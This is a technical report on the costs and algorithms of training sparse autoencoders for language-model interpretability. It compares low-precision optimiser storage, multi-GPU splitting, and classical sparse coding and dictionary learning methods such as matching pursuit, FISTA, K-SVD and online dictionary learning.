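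Faster training steps also require faster data loading. Lieberum and colleagues store activations as 32-bit numbers, so a batch of 4,096 from Gemma 2 9B is 59 megabytes. Processing one batch every 45 milliseconds requires 1.3 gigabytes per second, consistent with their report that training a single SAE requires reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. Steps five times faster would require five times that rate. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the load by having several training jobs for the same site share the servers that read activations from disk.

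### What fills the memory

Faster training helps only if the dictionary fits on the hardware. For each weight, training with Adam normally stores the weight, its gradient, and running averages of the gradient and of its square. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second to set the size of each weight's update. In 32-bit precision, each of these four numbers takes four bytes, so each weight needs 16 bytes, including eight for Adam's averages. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) cites those eight bytes as a reason to compress the averages.

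A million-latent SAE on Gemma-2-2B has 4.8 billion weights, so it needs 72 GiB of the H100's roughly 79 GiB of usable memory before it processes any tokens. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the scores for a million latents form a table of 4.3 billion numbers, which takes up another 16 GiB in 32-bit precision. A training step may hold several tables of that size at once.

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, at the interpretability company Goodfire, August 2026) measured how much of this storage low precision could save, using one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. At 262,144 latents, training entirely in 32-bit precision used 49.57 GiB and took 0.179 seconds per step. Training with running averages in 8 bits and weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with the same range as 32-bit but fewer digits, used 22.46 GiB and ran 1.41 times faster.

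The speedup doesn't reduce the cost estimates for Kimi K2, because they already assume 16-bit arithmetic. Low precision doesn't reduce the number of FLOPs. It mainly helps here by allowing larger dictionaries to fit on the same hardware.

Recomputing the widest tables in blocks of 65,536 latents, instead of storing them, also saves memory. At 524,288 latents with 8-bit averages, this cut peak memory from 44.63 to 22.93 GiB but made each step 39% slower. With recomputation, full precision could reach 524,288 latents on one GPU, and low precision doubled that to 1,048,576.

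An early bug hid the benefit of low precision. The program kept a few small quantities, such as offsets, in 32 bits for safety, but combining any of them with the widest table converted the whole table to 32 bits. As a result, every recipe ran out of memory at the same dictionary size.

### How little precision is enough

Chanind-goodfire compared eleven recipes using SAEs with 32,768 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens. The most revealing test used the first token of each sequence, which training had excluded. On Gemma, the activations for these tokens have almost 14 times the usual norm. The table gives the reconstruction error on these first tokens relative to full precision, along with memory and time per step at 1,048,576 latents.

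| Weights and matrix products | Adam's running averages | Relative error | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.0 | Does not fit | – |
| bf16 | bf16 | 1.2 | 54.4 GiB | 0.80 |
| bf16 | 8-bit integer, stochastic rounding | 2.1 | 45.5 GiB | 0.81 |
| bf16 | 8-bit integer | 23.5 | 45.5 GiB | 0.80 |
| bf16 | 4-bit integer | 24.4 | 77.3 GiB | 0.99 |
| 8-bit products | 8-bit integer | 30.9 | 45.5 GiB | 0.84 |
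| bf16 | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 | 45.5 GiB | 0.76 |

The other four recipes reduced the precision of the weights or the matrix products but kept the averages at 16 bits or more. Their errors were 0.98 to 1.05 times the full-precision error, though each result comes from a single run. The 4-bit recipe needed more memory than the 8-bit ones because the software expanded both averages to 32 bits during each update.

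The problem with 8-bit averages barely showed up in standard tests. Across 113 classification tasks, the difference in scores between SAEs trained with 8-bit averages and those trained in full precision was smaller than the variation between training runs. Only the 4-bit recipe was measurably worse on both models.

How much the 23-fold error matters depends on the use. Researchers often exclude the first token from training, as Lieberum and colleagues did, and they could ignore it afterwards too. But the problem isn't confined to the start of a sequence, since the error on special tokens later in Gemma's text was 27 times higher. The increase shows up on tokens with large activations, but activation size alone doesn't predict how big it is. Qwen's first tokens have activations 55 times as long as usual, yet their error rose only 5.6-fold.

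### Why 8-bit averages get stuck

The likely cause is rounding. With Goodfire's settings, each step keeps 99.9% of the old average of squared gradients and adds 0.1% of the new value. If 8 bits provide 256 evenly spaced levels between zero and the largest value in a block of weights, neighbouring levels are 0.0039 of the range apart. When the stored average is near the middle of the range and the new squared gradient is at the top, the average should rise by 0.0005 of the range. This is less than half the gap between levels, so rounding to the nearest level returns the average to its old value. The same happens at every later step, however many large gradients arrive.

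Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Limits of Low-Bit Optimizers*, call this signal swamping. They show that with evenly spaced 8-bit levels, a stored average gets stuck at every level once the old average carries about 99.9% of the weight in the new one. Adam also fails if a small average rounds down to zero, because dividing by its square root then produces an enormous update.

Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbouring levels at random, with probabilities that make the expected result correct. In the example above, the average would move up one level about 13% of the time. The random choice adds noise, which Xu and colleagues show is most harmful near zero, and this may be why a twofold error remains. Stochastic rounding needs no extra memory, and it made each step only 1.6% slower in the Goodfire runs. *BReD* (2026) proposes subtractive dithering as an alternative,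 which also gives the correct expected result but has less noise in the worst case.

Xu and colleagues studied optimisers in general, not SAEs. The most direct evidence from an SAE is a JumpReLU run in which chanind-goodfire tracked the learned thresholds. With 8-bit averages, the thresholds moved about 13 times less per step than with full-precision ones. They rose too slowly to switch latents off, so the SAE ended up with far more active latents than the full-precision version. Storing the thresholds' averages in 32 bits largely fixed this and took almost no extra memory, because each latent has only one threshold. This was a single short run, and it doesn't explain why errors in the other weights show up mainly on large activations.

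### From one GPU to the reference model

chanind-goodfire used 8-bit averages and recomputation to train a million-latent SAE on a single H100 that also held Gemma-2-2B. Training took 56.5 GiB of memory and 0.783 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens. The run lasted only 200 steps, which is enough to show that training is possible at this size but too short to judge the quality of the dictionary.

Training on 16 billion tokens would take 3.9 million steps, or about 850 GPU-hours at that speed. This is 35 days on one GPU and costs about $1,700 at $2 per hour. The 12dmT formula with 40% utilisation gives only 320 GPU-hours. By that formula, the run used about 15% of the chip's peak speed, partly because recomputation adds work that the formula leaves out.

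Kimi K2's activations are 3.1 times as wide as Gemma-2-2B's, so both the arithmetic and the number of weights grow by that factor. If the time per step grew in proportion, each dictionary in the wide target would take about 2,600 GPU-hours. All 183 would take about 480,000 GPU-hours and cost $970,000, up from the earlier estimate of $370,000. With a fully sparse step at 40% utilisation, they would cost about $61,000, but no published timing is close to that speed.

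A wide-target dictionary also wouldn't fit on one H100. It has 15 billion weights, and with bf16 weights and gradients and 8-bit averages it needs 84 GiB before counting the scores. A dictionary with half a million latents should fit. Kimi K2 would have to run on other machines, since its weights take about a terabyte even at one byte each.

### Splitting a dictionary across chips

The two main ways to train one SAE on several chips are data parallelism and tensor parallelism. In data parallelism, each chip holds the whole dictionary and processes different tokens, and the chips add their gradients together after every batch. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds some of the latents and processes every token. It computes the scores for its latents and their contribution to the reconstruction, and the chips then add these contributions together.

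Lieberum and colleagues used tensor parallelism for every dictionary with more than 16,384 latents because it reduced the data that chips had to exchange. For their 131,072-latent SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, data parallelism would require adding up gradients for 940 million weights per batch. Tensor parallelism instead requires adding up reconstructions, which for 4,096 tokens contain only 15 million numbers, 64 times fewer. For the smallest SAEs, loading activations was the bottleneck, so they used data parallelism, which let each chip load only its share of the tokens.

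The activation rule also affects communication between chips. TopK requires comparing scores across chips, while JumpReLU allows each chip's active latents to be identified independently. Gao and colleagues, who split their 16-million-latent SAE 512 ways, limit how many candidates each chip can send.

Zhuo and colleagues reduce communication further by splitting the encoder by latent and the decoder by coordinate, so the chips exchange only the active latents and their strengths. For an SAE on Kimi K2 with k = 100, that would be about 200 numbers per token in the forward pass, instead of the 7,168 in a full reconstruction. In their runs, communication time fell by 67%. McDougall and colleagues also split the decoders of their multi-layer dictionaries across many devices and used as little data parallelism as possible.

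Each dictionary for the near-complete target would have to be split across GPUs. Its 14 trillion weights would fill about 2,700 H100s at 16 bytes per weight, or about 1,000 with bf16 weights and gradients and 8-bit averages. The scores for a batch of 4,096 tokens would take another 8 terabytes in bf16, unless the program computed them in blocks.

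## Finding the active latents: from matching pursuit to trained encoders

The encoder forward pass accounts for nearly all the arithmetic left in a sparse training step. An SAE uses this pass to find the sparse code of an activation for a fixed dictionary, which is the first of dictionary learning's two subproblems. Solving this subproblem exactly is NP-hard, so every practical method approximates it. Classical methods do more work on each activation than an SAE, which stops after computing one score per latent.

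### Matching pursuit

Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced matching pursuit in 1993. It builds a code one latent at a time, tracking the residual, the part of the activation the code doesn't yet explain.

1. Take the inner product of the residual with every latent.
2. Pick the latent with the largest inner product, and add that number to the latent's strength.
3. Subtract the same amount of that latent from the residual, and repeat.

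In the earlier example of three latents spaced 120° apart, suppose latent 1 is active at strength 2 and latent 2 at strength 0.5. The activation is then (1.75, 0.43). A one-step encoder misses latent 2 because that latent's score is negative. Matching pursuit finds it on the second step.

| Step | Residual | Scores of latents 1, 2 and 3 | Pick | Strengths of latents 1 and 2 | Squared error left |
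|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.75, 0.43) | 1.75, −0.50, −1.25 | 1 | 1.75, 0 | 0.188 |
| 2 | (0, 0.43) | 0, 0.375, −0.375 | 2 | 1.75, 0.375 | 0.047 |
| 3 | (0.19, 0.11) | 0.19, 0, −0.19 | 1 | 1.94, 0.375 | 0.012 |
| 4 | (0, 0.11) | 0, 0.09, −0.09 | 2 | 1.94, 0.47 | 0.003 |

Subtracting latent 1 removes the interference that hid latent 2. The estimated strengths start too low because each step fits one latent without accounting for the other, but every further pair of steps cuts the remaining shortfall to a quarter of its previous size.

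Each step scores every latent, which takes 2dm FLOPs, the same as an encoder pass. With k = 100, coding one activation takes as much compute as 100 encoder passes, or about 17 times as much as a dense SAE training step. Coding all the activations for the basic target would take about 1.1% of Kimi K2's pretraining compute. For the wide target, it would take about 1.5 times the pretraining compute.

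### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), also from 1993, recomputes all the strengths after each pick by solving a least-squares problem over the latents picked so far. In the example, it gets strengths of exactly 2 and 0.5 after two picks. Each recomputation leaves the residual perpendicular to every latent already in the code, so OMP never picks the same one twice. The least-squares problems are small, and with k = 100 they add only about a thousandth to the computation needed for the scores.

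Both methods are greedy, meaning that they take the best next step without looking ahead, so they can pick a latent that isn't active. Suppose the dictionary contains a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the activation is a + b. The scores are 1, 1 and 1.2, so both methods wrongly pick c first. With two picks, OMP ends up with c and one of the right latents, and misses 22% of the activation's squared length. A third pick adds the other right latent, and least squares then sets the strength of c to zero. OMP can recover from a bad pick like this only if it is allowed more picks than there are active latents.

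The guarantee quoted earlier limits k according to the largest overlap between any two latents, so even a few similar latents can lower that limit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result that matching pursuit can still recover the active latents despite large overlaps, provided the overlaps occur within small groups. This condition is plausible for a language model, where latents for related concepts tend to resemble each other, but nobody can check it without knowing the true dictionary.

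### Batch-OMP and the Gram matrix

Most of the work in matching pursuit is repetitive. Each step changes the residual by a multiple of one latent, so the new scores differ from the old ones in a predictable way. If G is the Gram matrix, the m-by-m table of inner products between all pairs of latents, then subtracting latent j at strength s from the residual r changes the scores to

$$D^\top(r-s\,d_j)=D^\top r-s\,G_j,$$

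where $G_j$ is column j of the table. Once the table exists, each step is a lookup and a vector addition. This takes 2m FLOPs instead of 2dm. Ron Rubinstein, Michael Zibulevsky and Michael Elad applied the idea to OMP in 2008, under the name Batch-OMP.

For Kimi K2 at k = 100, matching pursuit without a Gram matrix needs 100 times as much arithmetic as an encoder pass. With a Gram matrix, it needs only 1.4% more than an encoder pass. Batch-OMP needs about 70% more than an encoder pass, because at each step it changes the strength of every latent in the code and has to subtract a column of the Gram matrix for each one.

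The time saved is smaller because lookups do very little arithmetic per byte read. For a basic-target dictionary, 100 columns of 32-bit numbers take up 52 megabytes per activation. Reading them from an H100's main memory takes about 16 microseconds, while the encoder pass takes about 5 microseconds at 40% utilisation.

Memory is the harder limit. The Gram matrix grows with the square of the number of latents and is m/d times as large as the dictionary. With 131,072 latents, it takes 69 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, which is most of an H100's memory. With about a million latents, it takes 4.4 terabytes, which would fill more than 50 H100s for just one of the wide target's 183 dictionaries. A billion latents would need 4 exabytes.

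The table must also be recomputed whenever the dictionary changes, which takes as much computation as encoding m activations. K-SVD and similar methods encode many activations between dictionary updates, so they can spread this computation across them. An SAE's dictionary changes after every training batch. With a million latents and batches of 131,072 tokens, recomputing the table each time would take eight times as much computation as encoding the batch.

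### L1 methods: ISTA and FISTA

Another classical approach drops the limit on k and penalises the total strength of the code, known as its L1 norm:

$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\|y-Dx\|_2^2+\lambda\|x\|_1.$$

This problem is convex, so a method that keeps moving downhill reaches the best answer. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) does this by repeating one update:

$$x\leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(x+\eta D^\top(y-Dx)\big).$$

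The part in brackets moves the strengths in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, with step size η. If strengths can't be negative, S then subtracts ηλ from each one and sets any negative result to zero.

On the same activation as before, with λ = 0.1 and η = 2/3, the first update sets the strength of latent 1 to 1.10 and the others to zero. The second raises latent 1 to 1.47 and leaves the others at zero. On the third, latent 2 becomes active at 0.09. The strengths eventually settle at 1.8 and 0.3. The right latents are active, but both strengths are 0.2 too low because the penalty shrinks them. Unlike matching pursuit, ISTA adjusts all the strengths together, and a latent that switches on by mistake can switch off again.

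FISTA (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) speeds up ISTA with momentum, starting each update from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. After t iterations, the objective is guaranteed to be within a constant times 1/t² of its minimum, compared with 1/t for ISTA. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 to 300 as the typical number of iterations. With dense arithmetic, each iteration takes about as much compute as two encoder passes, so finding a code takes the equivalent of 200 to 600 passes. But FISTA parallelises better than matching pursuit, where each pick depends on the one before.

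They also suggest combining the two matrix products in each update into one by precomputing a matrix based on the Gram matrix. This helps with small dictionaries, but for the basic target the combined matrix has so many entries that a dense iteration would take nine times as much arithmetic as it does with two separate products.

### From LISTA to the SAE encoder

In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed training a network to do in a few steps what ISTA does in many. Their starting point was that the ISTA update can take the form

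$$x\leftarrow S_\theta(Wx+By),$$

with $W=I-\eta G$ and $B=\eta D^\top$. Learned ISTA, or LISTA, turns a fixed number of these updates into the layers of a network. It then learns W, B and the thresholds θ separately for each layer. By Barin-Pacela and colleagues' account, 10 to 20 layers match the quality of more than 100 FISTA iterations. This is an example of amortised inference, in which training pays once for a function that can then code every new activation cheaply.

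An SAE encoder is a one-layer LISTA network. If the code starts at zero, Wx is zero and the first layer computes $S_\theta(By)$. When strengths are restricted to be positive, this is a ReLU encoder with weights B and offsets −θ. The matrix W subtracts one latent's interference from another's score, and it has m² entries for m latents. An SAE omits W, so it can have a million latents, which a standard LISTA network can't.

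The table gives the arithmetic needed to code one activation at k = 100, measured in encoder passes. For FISTA and LISTA, the intermediate codes are treated as dense.

| Method | Basic target | Wide target | Extra memory per wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 1 | 1 | None |
| Matching pursuit or OMP | 100 | 100 | None |
| Matching pursuit with a Gram matrix | 1.01 | 1.01 | 4.4 TB |
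| Batch-OMP | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.4 TB |
| FISTA, 100–300 iterations | 200–600 | 200–600 | None |
| LISTA, 10–20 layers | 175–370 | 1,300–2,800 | 40–84 TB |

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes a trained encoder produces and the best sparse codes available. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-step encoder always has such a gap. If a ReLU encoder without offsets recovered every code with up to two active latents, the score of latent i would have to equal its strength both when i is active alone and when latents i and j are active together. Scores add up before the ReLU, so latent j would have to contribute zero to the score of i. The same would hold for every pair, which would require m fully independent scores. This is impossible because the encoder computes all the scores from only d numbers, and d is smaller than m.

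The theorem shows only that recovery fails for some codes. Earlier results had shown that simple encoders recover most randomly drawn codes if training starts close enough to the right dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues point out that these results are compatible with the theorem, so the size of the gap in practice has to be measured.

To measure it, they generated activations from known dictionaries, mostly with 16 latents in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. Their score was the average correlation between the true strengths of each latent and those of the learned latent that best matched it. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, iterative sparse coding scored over 10% higher than an SAE on the codes and about 10% higher on the dictionary. It beat the SAE at almost every combination of size and sparsity. When the encoder only had to predict known codes, an MLP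 with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 latents in 200 dimensions. When they made some latents much more common than others, as is probably the case in a language model, sparse coding still scored higher than the SAE, but by less.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three encoders, each with 16,896 latents, on 406 million tokens from one layer of GPT-2 Small. A language model explained 500 latents per method, and a second copy used each explanation to predict which text would activate the latent. The median prediction score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative method with 100 steps per batch, and 0.83 for an encoder with one hidden layer. The iterative method's reconstruction error was slightly higher than the SAE's (0.070 against 0.061), but it used about half as many active latents. O'Neill and colleagues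 attribute its weaker results to poor tuning.

The better encoder had a hidden layer of 8,448 units, which gave it 11 times as many weights as the SAE's encoder. If the hidden layer stayed half as wide as the dictionary, the ratio would be about 10 for the basic target and 74 for the wide one. A hidden layer only as wide as Kimi K2's activations would add about 5% to the number of weights in the basic target's encoder, but the GPT-2 experiments didn't include one that narrow.

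### Matching pursuit inside an SAE

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) use matching pursuit as the encoder of an SAE and train the dictionary by gradient descent through the matching pursuit steps. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes the resulting MP-SAE as a TopK SAE that selects its latents one at a time instead of all at once. The MP-SAE has no encoder weights because it uses the dictionary to score the latents.

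Their clearest evidence comes from a synthetic tree of 20 concepts, some of which are special cases of others. Standard SAEs showed feature absorption, in which the latent for a specific concept merges with the latent for the general concept above it. The MP-SAE recovered the whole dictionary when concepts at the same level had correlations of 0 or 0.3, but only part of the structure at 0.6. At 0.9, every method did badly.

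On four vision models, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents. It also lets the user choose k after training, since each extra step can only reduce the error. A TopK SAE gets worse when k rises above its training value. The paper tested only one language model, a four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories, and the result about k held there too. It presents the MP-SAE only as suited to concepts with this kind of hierarchy, not as a better SAE overall.

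In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) also find that replacing some or all of the shared encoder with optimisation for each activation results in less absorption and fewer latents that never activate. They propose a compromise that groups latents pointing in similar directions.

Because an MP-SAE selects latents one at a time, its forward pass at k = 100 takes as much compute as 100 encoder passes. Training one for each position in the wide target would take more compute than pretraining Kimi K2. A Gram matrix would remove most of that arithmetic, but storing it would again take a lot of memory, and it would need frequent updates.

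### Better codes from the same dictionary

It would take much less compute to train an ordinary SAE and run a better search only on the activations someone wants to study. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 latents to test whether the codes from this approach still worked for new combinations of familiar concepts. One latent was active only alongside latents from one half of the dictionary in the training data, and alongside latents from the other half in the test data. A simple classifier then had to tell from the code whether that latent was strongly active.

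With the true dictionary, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, FISTA gave no consistent improvement over the SAE's encoder. For most types of SAE, correlations with the true strengths stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, whether the codes came from the encoder, FISTA, or FISTA starting at the encoder's output. An alternating method that used FISTA throughout training, and so learned its own dictionary, reached correlations of 0.75 to 0.95. Changing the penalty λ over three orders of magnitude made little difference.

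The latents in the SAE dictionaries mostly pointed in the wrong directions, and no search for the active latents can correct those directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state this more firmly in their main text than in their appendix, where running FISTA on an SAE's dictionary closes part of the gap. TopK SAEs were an exception at small sizes, where a dictionary of 100 latents was nearly as good as the alternating method's.

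A better search may therefore be most useful during training, where it also takes the most compute. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because the alternating method also updates its dictionary differently. The alternating method's advantage also disappeared at larger sizes. With 5,000 latents, 1/26 of the number in the basic target, neither method found the right directions. At that size, a TopK SAE set to activate the correct number of latents chose the correct ones only 3% of the time.

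The differences were small on real activations. In tests on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 latents, classifiers trained on the alternating method's codes averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These tests didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, so they can't show whether the failure seen on synthetic data also happens in language models.

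### Are iterative methods "too strong"?

Bricken and colleagues worried that an iterative method might find features that the model cannot access. None of these experiments tests whether the model can access the features found. The GPT-2 scores measure only how easy the latents are to explain, no model uses the synthetic activations, and the Gemma classifiers show that the codes contain information without showing that Gemma uses it.

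A calculation by Barin-Pacela and colleagues gives the objection some support. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, a search needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones, while a linear readout needs about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. Kimi K2's width of 7,168 falls between these figures, and each of its layers begins by applying linear maps to its input. A search could therefore recover concepts that a single layer can't extract cleanly, though the model might still be able to use them across its 61 layers. O'Neill and colleagues similarly argue that limiting SAEs to one-step encoders is too restrictive when the representations come from many rounds of attention and MLP computation.

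A search can also be too strong in the sense that it reduces reconstruction error by picking inactive latents. In the example with latents a, b and c, picking the inactive latent c removed 72% of the squared error. Costa and colleagues found that matching pursuit had lower reconstruction error at the same k on vision models, but this is weak evidence that it found the right latents, because it picks whichever latent fits best. On the present evidence, the objection that a search can be too strong is a reason to check latents by intervention, but not to rule out iterative methods.

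### Avoiding most of the scores

An SAE computes a million scores and discards all but about 100. Maximum inner product search could reduce this computation by finding the largest inner products without computing them all. Databases and recommendation systems rely on fast approximate versions of it.

Locality-sensitive hashing is one such method. It sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to land in the same bucket, and a search then looks only in the buckets that match the query. One way to build the buckets is to draw random planes through the origin and record which side of each plane a vector is on. According to *kNN Attention Demystified* (2024), a search over m items takes time of about $m^\rho$, with

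$$\rho=\frac{\log p_1}{\log p_2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that a similar and a dissimilar pair match.

Active latents are hard to find this way because they are not very similar to the activation. If 100 latents are active at equal strength and nearly perpendicular, each has a cosine of only 0.1 with the activation. A random plane puts such a latent on the same side as the activation 53% of the time, compared with 50% for an unrelated latent. That makes ρ about 0.91. With a million latents, the search would examine about 300,000 of them, a 3.4-fold reduction. With fully sparse training steps, the wide target would then need about 0.4% of pretraining compute instead of 1.5%. The hash tables would hold about 3×10¹¹ entries and take up over a terabyte. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) quotes a better bound for ρ, but it would increase the reduction only to about fourfold.

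Strong latents are much easier to find, with a saving of about 300 times at a cosine of 0.5. Hashing could therefore pick out the few latents that dominate an activation, but it would be less effective at finding the rest. Like an SAE, it would also miss any latent whose first score is low because of interference. These estimates are theoretical, and practical search indexes may do better on real activations. *TENNOR* (2026) describes SLIDE, which uses hashing during training to select which parts of a network to compute. But the dictionary changes during training, so the program would have to keep rehashing the latents.

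Product keys, which Guillaume Lample and colleagues proposed in 2019 for memory layers in language models, avoid hashing by restricting the encoder. The program splits the activation into two halves and compares each half with its own set of 1,024 short vectors. Each latent corresponds to a pair of short vectors, one from each set, so there are 1,048,576 latents. A latent's score is the sum of its two half-scores. The 100 highest-scoring latents must come from the 100 highest-scoring short vectors in each set, so the program needs to check at most 10,000 sums.

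Scoring then takes about 15 million FLOPs per activation instead of 15 billion. With the sparse products included, a training step would need about 700 times less arithmetic, and training the wide target would take about 0.002% of pretraining compute. Training time would fall by much less, because sparse arithmetic runs slowly and the optimiser still updates every decoder weight.

However, 1,024 latents share each short vector, so the encoder can't tune each latent's score separately. A one-step encoder misses active latents even when it has a full set of weights for each one, and this sharing could make it miss more. SAE researchers have mostly tried other shortcuts, such as routing each activation to one group of latents or factorising the encoder, which also restrict the form of the dictionary or encoder.

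## Updating the dictionary: from whole-dataset methods to online learning

With the sparse codes held fixed, finding the best dictionary is a least-squares problem, the easier of dictionary learning's two subproblems. SAE training takes one small gradient step towards the solution per batch, while classical methods move much further towards it. A better update can't much reduce the arithmetic in a training step, because in a fully sparse step on the basic target, everything except the encoder forward pass already accounts for only about 0.3% of the total. But if each batch improves the dictionary more, training may need fewer batches and therefore fewer tokens.

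### The method of optimal directions

Kjersti Engan and colleagues introduced the method of optimal directions (MOD) in 1999. It codes every activation in the data set, usually with OMP, and then solves the least-squares problem exactly:

$$D=YX^\top\,(XX^\top)^{-1}.$$

The method rescales each latent to length one, codes all the activations again with the new dictionary, and repeats.

The matrix $XX^\top$ is m-by-m, and its entry for latents i and j is the product of their strengths, summed over all tokens. In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) called MOD nearly impractical for very large dictionaries because it has to invert this matrix. Their experiments used dictionaries of 50 and 441 elements.

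GPUs have since raised that limit considerably. Solving for a basic-target dictionary takes about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or a few seconds at 16-bit speed, though a stable solution needs higher precision, which takes longer. A wide-target dictionary takes about 4×10¹⁷ FLOPs, or 0.03% of the compute for training the same dictionary as an SAE. Storing the table is a bigger obstacle, because it is as large as the Gram matrix. With a billion latents, the arithmetic is impractical too, since one solution would take about four times as much compute as training an SAE of that size on a trillion tokens.

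### K-SVD

K-SVD avoids the inversion by updating one latent at a time. To update latent j, it takes only the activations on which that latent is active and subtracts what all the other latents contribute to them. Call the result $E_j$, and let $s_j$ list the strengths of latent j on those tokens. K-SVD then solves

$$\min_{d_j,\,s_j}\ \|E_j-d_j\,s_j^\top\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d_j\|_2=1.$$

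The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the exact answer. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each a column times a row, in order of size:

$$E_j=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots$$

The first piece is the best approximation of this form, so the new latent is $u_1$ and its new strengths are $\sigma_1v_1$. K-SVD leaves out the tokens on which latent j is inactive to keep the codes sparse. If it included them, the SVD would give the latent a nonzero strength on almost every token.

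In the first worked example, latent 1 coded the activations (2, 0.2) and (1, 0.4) at strengths 2 and 1. Updating the direction and then the strengths reduced the squared error from 0.20 to 0.070 in two steps. K-SVD updates both together and reaches the same error in one step, with direction (0.99, 0.16) and strengths 2.01 and 1.05. Aharon and colleagues say this joint update speeds convergence because each latent's update can use the improved strengths of the latents before it.

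That dependence also makes K-SVD slow, because the m decompositions have to run one after another. When Aharon and colleagues updated all the latents in parallel from the same old codes, the algorithm typically needed more than four times as many iterations and found a worse solution. Each round also goes through the whole data set. For a basic-target dictionary trained on 3 billion tokens, the average $E_j$ would have 2.3 million columns and take up 66 gigabytes, and each round would have to decompose 131,072 such matrices in sequence.

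### Online dictionary learning

Mairal and colleagues removed the need to return to old data. Their algorithm starts with two empty tables, A (m by m) and B (d by m), and repeats three steps.

1. **Code a small batch.** Find a sparse code x for each activation y in the batch, using the current dictionary and a penalty on total strength.
2. **Add to the summaries.** For each activation, add $xx^\top$ to A and $yx^\top$ to B. The activation and its code can then go.
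3. **Update each latent in turn.** With $a_j$ and $b_j$ as column j of A and B, compute

$$u_j=d_j+\frac{1}{A_{jj}}\,(b_j-Da_j),\qquad d_j\leftarrow\frac{u_j}{\max(\|u_j\|_2,\,1)}.$$

The two tables are enough because the squared error over all past tokens depends on the data only through them:

$$\tfrac12\sum_t\|y_t-Dx_t\|_2^2=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(D^\top DA)-\mathrm{Tr}(D^\top B)+\text{constant}.$$

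A and B are running versions of MOD's $XX^\top$ and $YX^\top$. Instead of inverting A, the online algorithm updates the dictionary one column at a time. One pass over the columns per batch is usually enough because the dictionary changes little between batches.

If the first batch is the two activations from the K-SVD example, then $A_{11}=5$ and $b_1=(5,\,0.8)$, so latent 1 becomes (0.99, 0.16). The best code for a third activation, (1.5, −0.3), is latent 1 at strength 1.43. Adding it gives $A_{11}=7.06$ and $b_1=(7.15,\,0.37)$, so latent 1 becomes (1.00, 0.05). All three activations affect the result, although the algorithm no longer stores any of them.

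The codes in the tables are out of date because they were computed with older dictionaries. Mairal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error computed from these old codes converges to the same value as the error computed from fresh ones. The dictionary also approaches a stationary point, where no small change reduces the error, though it may not be the best dictionary overall. In practice, they also give older examples less weight, which helped on data sets of more than 100,000 patches.

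They compared the algorithm with two alternatives on three sets of a million image patches, with dictionaries of 256 to 1,024 elements. The online version beat the whole-dataset version at every training-set size and every level of precision, often by a large factor. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the dictionary using only the gradient from the current batch, gave similar results to the online version when its step size was well chosen. Finding that step size took a search over two parameters, whereas the online algorithm worked well with little tuning. In a larger demonstration, the online algorithm learned 256 elements from 7 million colour patches in about eight minutes on eight processor cores.

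### Can A be made smaller?

The matrix $A$ has the same shape as the Gram matrix, so storing it runs into the same memory limit. Updating every latent once also takes $2dm^2$ FLOPs, as much as recomputing the Gram matrix.

Even with sparse codes, A doesn't stay sparse for long. Each token adds to only 10,000 entries when k = 100, but these additions accumulate. If all latents were equally common and independent, a given pair would be active together about 1,700 times in the basic target's 3 billion tokens and about 145 times in the wide target's 16 billion, so almost every entry would be nonzero. In the near-complete target, only about 1% of entries would be nonzero, but that is still 10¹⁶ entries.

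Discarding small entries is more promising. Keeping only the 1,000 largest entries for each latent would shrink a wide dictionary's table from 4.4 terabytes to about 8 gigabytes, and updating all the latents would take less than 1% as much compute as encoding a batch of 131,072. Mairal and colleagues observed that A's entries often concentrate on the diagonal and, where a group of latents closely resemble one another, in that group's block. But they kept the whole table, so their experiments don't measure the damage from discarding the smaller entries.

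Keeping only the diagonal can badly distort a latent's direction. Suppose latent 1 is (1, 0) and stands for a general concept, while latent 2 is (0, 1) and stands for a special case of it. Latent 2 is active only when latent 1 is, and both have strength 1, so the activation is (1, 1) whenever latent 2 is active. The full update subtracts latent 1's contribution and correctly leaves latent 2 at (0, 1). Without the off-diagonal entries, the update sets latent 2 to the average activation when it is active, (1, 1), which is 45° off. Latent 2 now includes the general concept's direction as well as its own, as in feature absorption.

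### Adam as an approximate online update

There is a way to use only the diagonal without this error, and SAE training already comes close to it. The bracket in the online update is a sum over past tokens:

$$b_j-Da_j=\sum_t x_{jt}\,(y_t-Dx_t).$$

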